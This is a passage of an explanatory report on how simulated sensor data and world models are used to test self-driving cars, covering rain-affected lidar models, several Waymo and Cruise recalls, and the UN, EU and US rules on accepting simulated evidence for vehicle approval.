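| Hurricane | 0.476 | −19% | 0.081 |
| Fog | 0.478 | −19% | 0.169 |
| Snow | 0.543 | −7% | 0.157 |

Some of this is plausible. Fog removed returns from beyond 50 metres, as extinction would. The average return was brighter in fog, but this need not be an error, since losing faint distant echoes raises the mean. Rain removed returns mainly from the nearby road, where a wet surface matters much more than extinction. The model may have learned this wet-surface effect from recordings, and physical rain programs tend to leave it out.

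The lidar lost fewer points in a hurricane than in ordinary rain, which is hard to accept. The word "rain" also doesn't specify a rate, so an engineer cannot ask for 10 mm/h and check the result against a formula or a test chamber.

The scene also changes between runs. Two sunny runs with the same layout but different random starting noise differed by about 6 metres in the average measured distance. Changing the weather while keeping the same noise shifted distances by 3 to 5 metres. If the software brakes later in the rainy version, the cause may be a change in the scene rather than the rain. NVIDIA compared the generated rain only with generated sunshine, so the experiment shows that the prompt affects the lidar data, but not that the effect is correct.

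One hybrid method comes closer to being checked against real weather. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* uses the physics-based program by Kilic and colleagues to determine which points disappear and where false points appear. A neural network, trained on real recordings of rain and snow with a penalty for straying from a physical formula, then sets the brightness of each point. The resulting values closely resembled the real ones.

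The real recordings therefore test the brightness, while the missing points still depend on the physical program. The formula also assumes precipitation of 30 mm/h throughout, regardless of how much fell during the recordings. It is printed without a unit, but the same expression gives decibels per kilometre in Kilic's work, and using that number directly in the exponential would make the extinction 4.3 times too strong.

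### Events missing from the recordings

Developers most want simulated tests for events that their cars have rarely encountered. A model trained on recorded driving is least reliable for those events because it has few or no examples to learn from. It will still produce output that may look convincing.

Even a large set of driving recordings can contain few crashes. OmniDreams learned from about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 650,000 miles, over which a human driver would be in about two reported crashes. NVIDIA's engineers search their recordings for rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users, and give those clips extra weight in training. This makes the model better at the rare events it has examples of, but does not teach it about kinds of crash that are missing from the recordings.

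Developers reply that their models learn from far more than driving footage. Genie 3 and NVIDIA's Cosmos trained on broad collections of video before they learned anything specific to cars, so a flooded street or a mattress on the road need not come from the fleet's own recordings. This is a good answer for cameras but a much weaker one for lidar, because ordinary video contains no lidar data. Models have to learn how images correspond to point clouds from vehicles that carry the sensor.

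In the flooded cul-de-sac, real water would reflect many slanting lidar beams away from the sensor and leave a hole in the point cloud. If the fleet has rarely recorded deep water, the model may instead generate a flat, solid surface, which the driving software could classify as road. Nobody can run a paired test in a tornado to check this against real lidar data.

A second reply is that engineers use these simulators to find faults, and do not need them to estimate how often faults occur. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes runs that start from a recording made just before a known failure, after which the world model generates what happens next as the driving software reacts. Engineers can then study the failure and check that a new version does not repeat it. Because the failure happened on the road, the simulation stays close to real data. For newly invented scenes, a false alarm leads to little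 more than an unneeded track test.

If the software drives safely through a hundred generated storms, that may be because the software is good or because the storms interfere with the lidar less than real ones would. Engineers also have to think of an event before they can request it. A Waymo spokeswoman said the World Model "can simulate virtually any scene" but declined to say whether the company had simulated encounters with stopped school buses or large power cuts, according to TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

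The driving software may also share the simulator's gaps. NVIDIA has trained a driving model that starts from OmniDreams, and the new model had fewer collisions than an earlier one five times its size. OmniDreams would be a weak test of such a driver, because whatever the training data lacked would be missing from both the driver and the test.

A world model also does not provide the event frequencies needed to estimate a crash rate. Developers deliberately distort these frequencies by giving rare clips extra weight, and people who upload dashcam videos favour dramatic moments.

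## Failures on public roads after simulated testing

A road failure proves that something can go wrong, and often shows how, but not how frequently. Companies that recall vehicles must describe the defect to NHTSA. Waymo's recall filings on floods, school buses and construction zones do not mention simulation, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo simulated these scenarios and missed the faults or never simulated them.

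### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving through San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. The car detected water that it classified as potentially impassable, slowed down and drove into it. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, Texas Public Radio (2026) reports. Nobody was hurt.

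Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the reason for treating faster roads differently is not public. The behaviour may have been a deliberate trade-off, because stopping in a live lane on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

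The recorded fault is therefore in the decision. The real sensors had detected the water, so a better sensor model alone would not have exposed the fault. Perception may still have contributed, since the software was unsure whether the water was passable. Lidar cannot measure the depth of muddy water because its light does not reach the road underneath.

A simulator needed two things to expose the fault: a flooded lane on a fast road and a reason to count driving into it as a failure. That reason could have come from physics, since a car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and has an underside of 9 square metres starts to float when the water rises about 24 centimetres above its underside, if none leaks in. Its tyres lose grip before that. But a vehicle dynamics model built for ordinary roads doesn't include buoyancy, so the simulated car would slow down, drive through the water and come out on the other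 side. The run would count as a pass unless an engineer had written a rule against entering deep water.

Waymo had foreseen floods as a hazard. Ten weeks earlier, it had shown its world model simulating a flooded cul-de-sac. But a cul-de-sac is a slow street, and the defect affected faster roads. Waymo has not published whether it had also simulated floods on those. After the accident, it reviewed scenarios with flooded roads and found room for improvement, according to KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

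### Limits that depend on the forecast

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was an interim remedy that left the decision fault for a later software update. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report describing one. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to have published such a description since.

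On 20 May, a month after the limits took effect, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to water from a burst main, which no forecast would predict.

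An Atlanta passenger told the same newspaper that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. Testing that manoeuvre on dry ground cannot show whether the car will choose a dry place to stop.

In San Francisco, the cars made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during a storm on 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. It agreed to pause again from 23 November, before more heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

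The April defect concerned only higher-speed roads, so it is unclear from these stops whether Waymo has changed its software. The stops show that checking whether a car stays out of the water is too simple a test, because a car that blocks the shallowest lane would pass. A useful simulation would include the queue behind the car and other drivers crossing the water, since their progress shows how deep it is.

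### Stopped school buses

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early.

Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An older feature already made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove off to clear the way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so testing the prediction software separately could easily have missed it.

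Waymo found the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of media reports. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Engineers might have found this fault without simulated sensors by replaying recordings of stops where earlier software had waited correctly and checking whether the new version planned to move while the bus lights were still flashing. Road tests before the release would have been less useful because most US schools close for the summer. Either kind of test would also have had to count passing the bus as a failure, even if the car hit nobody.

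Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but the Austin incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, is examining, happened after the installation was complete.

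In November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). NHTSA has not yet established whether the original fault remained or the later incidents had another cause. In either case, the version that passed validation still drove past stopped school buses.

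Waymo also tested with real buses, bringing two cars to a four-hour session in a car park with seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News. The person who supplied the buses said that two or three more violations followed. The session reproduced the appearance of real buses, but a car park has no through traffic, and four hours is a short time to find rare failures. A car that fails in one encounter out of 200 has a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 staged encounters without a mistake.

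### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden police officer

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to its software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

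The 13 entries happened on only three days. Cars in a fleet run similar software and can make the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another. The fleet's miles therefore can't be treated as independent, and 13 cars failing at a few sites give less information than 13 separate failures would. The clustering also suggests that the failures were not freak events. If several cars in a row fail at a site, a simulation of that site with realistic signs and cones would probably reproduce the failure within a few runs. The simulated tests more likely lacked such scenes than a rare sensor error.

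Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. After further incidents in construction zones, California barred its cars from freeways in November, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the US. It then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes but did not yet have a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

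A second recall on the same day followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. In a simulator that gives the software every person's true position, the officer never disappears, so the software never has to remember an instruction from someone it can't detect. Testing for this failure requires a simulated officer who behaves realistically and a sensor model that blocks line of sight, which even a crude model can do. Together the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

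### After the first impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA the following month, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

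Many simulated tests only record whether a collision happens, and tests that end there cannot cover what the car did after this impact. A test would have had to continue past the impact, simulate sensor data with a person under the car, and score the car's next actions. Pulling over, usually a safe response, caused further injury here because the software had misinterpreted the collision. The recall report does not establish whether Cruise had ever simulated a pedestrian trapped under the car.

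### Fog, glare and dust

The sensor effects discussed earlier are central to an investigation of Tesla that NHTSA opened in October 2024. It covers four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's FSD software was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. FSD (Supervised) is a level 2 system, so a person has to supervise it.

The system relies mainly on cameras, so a simulator for these crashes would have to reproduce how low sun washes out an image and how dust hides a person. These effects would have to develop gradually, because the software must also recognise when its cameras have become unreliable. The simulator would also need a model of the human supervisor. If the software alerts the driver one second before a collision, the result depends on whether the driver was already looking at the road. A test that assumes an attentive driver would make the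 system seem safer than it is with a distracted one.

### Situations nobody thought to simulate

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* records that on 11 December 2023 a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, and the pickup was at an angle that made it stick out into the next lane. A traffic model in which every vehicle moves in the direction it faces gives this scene a probability of zero, so importance sampling cannot produce it.

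Other recalls concern familiar objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Engineers know that car parks have chains across their entrances, but a chain is thin enough to fall between lidar beams. At 20 metres, beams with a vertical spacing of 0.4 degrees are 14 centimetres apart. Waymo left the cause blank here too, so the record does not show whether the lidar missed the chains or the software ignored them.

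A company can estimate how much its list of scenarios leaves out. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a method during their wartime codebreaking. If a fleet has recorded N incidents, and n₁ kinds of incident have occurred exactly once, then

probability that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

If a fleet has had 200 incidents and 12 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6 per cent (12/200). The seven Waymo recalls described here fall into six kinds, if construction zones and closed freeway lanes count as one. Five of those kinds occur once, which gives 5/7, or 71 per cent. That figure is rough and probably too high, because each recall groups many incidents together and a successful fix prevents repeats. The method also assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so it underestimates the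 chance of a new kind of incident when a company moves to a new city.

### Why the recalls do not give a failure rate

When a simulator catches a fault, engineers usually repair it and nobody outside the company hears about it. Suppose one company's software starts with 700 serious faults and its simulator catches 99 per cent of them, while another company's software starts with 14 and its simulator catches half. After repairs, each company releases a vehicle with seven faults, so their recall records could be identical even though the first simulator is far better.

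The number of recalls also grows with the distance a fleet drives and with how closely regulators and journalists watch it. Waymo appears in most of these cases partly because it has the largest US robotaxi fleet. Its many recalls are consistent with its low injury rate, since most of these faults led to traffic violations or stranded cars and few to injuries.

Companies could learn more from each incident by recreating it in the simulator they used beforehand and running the software version involved. If the software fails the simulated test as it failed on the road, the simulator was adequate and the scenario was missing from the tests. If it drives safely, the simulated sensors, physics or road users were wrong in a way that mattered. If it repeats its behavior on the road but passes the test, the definition of failure needs correcting. Waymo's review of flooded-road scenarios after the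 San Antonio accident may have included such a comparison, but the company has published no results from it.

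## Approval rules: when a regulator accepts simulated evidence

No federal rule required Waymo to show a regulator its simulations before it put driverless cars on US roads. Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it, so officials there must decide how much simulated evidence to accept. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first worldwide rules on automated vehicles. The rules let manufacturers use simulation as part of their evidence if they can show that the simulator is credible.

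### Two instruments and their dates

There are two sets of rules with closely related content, because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that is also open to countries without type approval, such as the US.

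GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries that signed the 1998 agreement are expected to start bringing all or part of GTR 26 into national law, and any country that finds it cannot do so tells the UN why in writing. China's delegate said that China's national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules.

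Regulation 185 will apply sooner. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the expected date of entry into force as about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. It covers automation levels 3 to 5, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells validation software.

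### The safety case

Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to Gardner (2026), a lawyer's summary, the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk to anyone. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real driving.

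Manufacturers use simulation in a safety case to support particular claims. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians in rain and cite 10,000 simulated runs. Those runs count as evidence only if the simulated lidar does not detect pedestrians earlier than the real one would, which the manufacturer has to support with paired real and simulated tests.

The rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley notes that the draft of GTR 26 set no quantitative performance requirements. Two weeks before the vote, a proposed amendment added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain (the linked programs that produce the results).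 GlobalAutoRegs lists the amendment among the June papers.

Assessors check the safety case with "confirmatory" tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of this part of Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, assessors may choose scenarios in light of the claims in the safety case, and may run some tests virtually if these lie within the toolchain's scope. A virtual confirmatory test can reveal that a manufacturer chose only easy scenarios. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, the test repeats any error in that simulator's rain model.

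GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a guidance document that pairs the legal text with explanations and examples, including some on simulator credibility. The guidance creates no new requirements, and only the two regulations are authoritative (GlobalAutoRegs). A fidelity threshold in the guidance would therefore not be binding.

### Monitoring after release

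Manufacturers have to keep monitoring their vehicles after release, report safety-related incidents and fit a device that records relevant data. Crashes are too rare to give quick feedback, so the Commission has studied early warning signs. It tested several on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the best sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

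Such indicators can miss dangerous events in bad weather if they rely on the vehicle's own perception. If rain hides a pedestrian from the sensors and the car narrowly avoids hitting them, its log will not record the pedestrian.

### What the EU requires of a simulator

Since 2022, the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles has included detailed rules on simulator credibility. They apply to vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park, but not to level 3 systems, which the EU leaves to UN rules. The UN also takes this approach. Its Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, has an annex with almost the same title as the EU's rules.

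The European Commission requires the manufacturer to submit a "simulation handbook" on the following topics.

| Topic | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Versions | Each toolchain version behind the certification data, with a way to trace every result to its version |
| Staff | The competence of the teams that validate the simulator and of those that run the virtual tests |
| Data | The measurements behind each model, their quality, and how engineers calibrated the model to them |
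| Assumptions | The modelling assumptions, their effect on the simulator's limits, and the fidelity the tests need |
| Verification | Checks for coding faults, estimates of numerical error, and the inputs that change results most |
| Validation | The scenarios, measures and agreement thresholds for comparing simulation with physical tests |
| Uncertainty | How far errors in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model could change the results |

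No row of the table includes a numerical threshold for fidelity. The manufacturer chooses the measures, sets its own tolerance and justifies that tolerance for the purpose of the test. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin. A lidar model that overestimates range by 10 per cent might therefore be accepted for tests in a car park but rejected for tests on a motorway.

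The validation scenarios must be sufficient to ensure that the simulation toolchain performs the same way in other scenarios. No finite set of tests can ensure this, so in practice the manufacturer has to argue from physics that nothing changes abruptly between the tested conditions.

The regulation is unclear about whether the authority or the manufacturer judges the staff. It bars the authority from substituting its judgment "with that of the manufacturer", which literally means that the authority must form its own view. If the drafters meant "for" instead of "with", the authority must accept the manufacturer's view.

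The authority examines the handbook and may run physical tests of the complete toolchain. It must also carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, which simulation cannot replace. These tests cover situations relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain, including pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles cutting in.

### Sensor models and weather in the EU text

The EU's list of components to validate includes lidar, radar, camera and weather models, but manufacturers may use "one or more" of the listed validation approaches. A manufacturer could compare the whole simulated vehicle with the real one and never check the rain model separately. Two errors might then cancel out at the tested distance but not at others, for instance if the simulated rain absorbs too much light and the simulated road surface is too bright.

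The regulation lists heavy rain and low sun as conditions for critical scenarios. It requires physical tests under different environmental conditions. For conditions the tests leave out, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. Simulation is one obvious way to do that.

In any weather, an automated vehicle must avoid colliding with a vehicle that cuts in 60 km/h slower if the time to collision is more than 1.64 seconds. That figure assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 4, the automated vehicle needs 2.33 seconds. A simulator that uses dry-road tyre grip would therefore pass a manoeuvre that ends in a crash on a wet road, even with a perfect lidar model.

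*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. Manufacturers could previously register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a fully automated type per year. The Commission intends to lift this limit step by step, starting with automated valet parking, for which the amendment adds technical requirements, including a top speed of 30 km/h. The amendment does not change the existing requirements for simulators. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on how to assess simulators.

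### The United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards, but no federal standard specifies what simulation evidence a manufacturer must have. Many of the standards were written when every car had a driver, and NHTSA has studied how 81 of them apply to automated vehicles.

In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR 26, including whether it conflicts with existing US standards. The same month, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency asked which safety standards have become "vestigial", meaning they may add cost without a meaningful safety benefit. Federal policy has thus moved mainly towards removing obstacles.

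On 31 July the agency began to update its guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases, construction zones, behaviour after a crash, and "Verification and Validation with Advanced Testing Methodologies". Comments are open until July 2027, and the updated guidance will remain voluntary. States can be stricter. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways on 17 November 2026, KTVU reported.

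A US developer can release a vehicle without any federal official having examined the simulator used to test it. The main federal checks are crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. Waymo's crash record under this system is far better evidence on injuries than any simulation, but almost all of it came after release.

### A worked example: heavy rain on a motorway

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval under Regulation 185 for a level 3 motorway system that can drive in rain of up to 30 mm/h. It wants to use simulation to show how fast the system can safely drive in the rain. The system's lidar detects the back of a stopped car at 200 metres in clear air. The EU's handbook does not apply to level 3, but its headings are a practical guide to what the safety case would need.

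The manufacturer first states the scope: one lidar model, rain of up to 30 mm/h, a wet road with braking at 4 metres per second squared, and one second between detection and braking. It also lists what the toolchain leaves out, such as spray from lorries, so a claim about following a lorry would need other evidence.

In the Cerema chamber, two lidars kept about 80 per cent of their signal from a panel 23 metres away in rain of 30 mm/h, while the drop-size formula predicts 87 per cent. The difference may come from the rain in the air, in which case it grows with distance, or from the wet panel, in which case it does not. The EU asks manufacturers to compare different modelling approaches where possible, and the results differ greatly.

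| Assumption | Detection distance in the rain | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural drop sizes | 132 m | 103 km/h |
| Extinction that explains the whole loss in the chamber | 115 m | 96 km/h |
| The same, with a wet film on the sensor's cover | 90 m | 83 km/h |
| Goodin's formula | 26 m | 40 km/h |

The film lets through 70 per cent of the light in each direction. Measurements in rain with realistic drops contradict Goodin's formula, so the manufacturer can reject it. The published evidence does not rule out the other three assumptions, because nobody has tested heavy rain with a target 100 metres away. The manufacturer can either accept a speed limit of about 80 km/h as its safety margin or take measurements at the missing distances itself, for example on a long track in natural rain with a disdrometer beside the beam.

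A simulator that places raindrops at random gives a slightly different result on every run. The EU requires the manufacturer to report this variation and to be able to replay any run exactly. An assessor can then check whether a late detection came from the random position of one drop or from a fault in the software. The manufacturer also has to test the code against cases with a known answer. With the rain rate set to zero, for instance, the lidar should detect the stopped car at exactly 200 metres.

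When rain exceeds the 30 mm/h limit, a level 3 system asks the driver to take over and has to keep driving until the driver does. At 96 km/h the car covers about 130 metres in five seconds, and in a cloudburst the rain may reach 50 mm/h during that time. The rain model therefore has to be valid well above the limit the manufacturer seeks approval for. It also has to show whether the car detects that the rain has passed the limit.

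An assessor could test the simulator by choosing a target, a distance and a rain setting, and asking the manufacturer to predict the result before both sides measure it. This test would be hard to game because the manufacturer could not tune the model to it in advance.

### Objections and replies

The assessor depends on the manufacturer for the simulator, the validation data and most of the knowledge of how the sensor works. Audits and witnessed tests reduce this dependence but do not remove it. If an assessor runs 20 of the surprise comparisons described above and all of them match, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14 per cent. Such tests would often expose a careless manufacturer but would often miss a rare fault.

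Mutual recognition makes each authority's assessment more important, because its approval opens the market in other countries. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore apply to whichever authority examines its rain model least strictly, and officials elsewhere might never examine the model. Shared guidance should narrow the differences between authorities, but how to qualify the assessors is still unresolved. A UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones also left credibility levels and safety margins unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

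A second complaint is that "no unreasonable risk" sets no numerical limit. A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this rate at 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars. A binding limit on deaths would thus push manufacturers towards calculations that nobody could check on the road. Regulators instead compare the vehicle with a careful driver in specific situations. For cut-ins, the UN uses a model of a competent and careful driver.

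That reply works for deaths but not for fidelity, which engineers can measure. Regulators could set a limit in seconds of braking delay and let manufacturers argue for exceptions. A limit in metres would make little sense, because an error of 10 metres in detection distance amounts to 0.4 seconds of travel at 96 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h. Until regulators set a limit, two manufacturers with equally good simulators can set different tolerances, and both can pass.

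In September 2026 the UK listed gaps in UN Regulation 185, where some requirements have no provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to trace and reproduce. An assessor of such a system may have no list of detected objects to compare between simulation and reality, and may only be able to compare how the car drives.

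The shortage of rain data is the hardest problem to solve by writing rules. However, a manufacturer can leave heavy rain (above 10 mm/h) out of the operational design domain, gather data in lighter rain and apply for a wider domain later.

Monitoring the fleet is sensible, but a fleet that stops in heavy rain provides almost no driverless data about heavy rain. The manufacturer would still need test cars with safety drivers, and those cars would need to record the rain. The EU's list of data to store for each incident includes the time, the position and the software version, but not the weather. Investigators could look up readings from the nearest rain gauge, but it may be several kilometres from the car.
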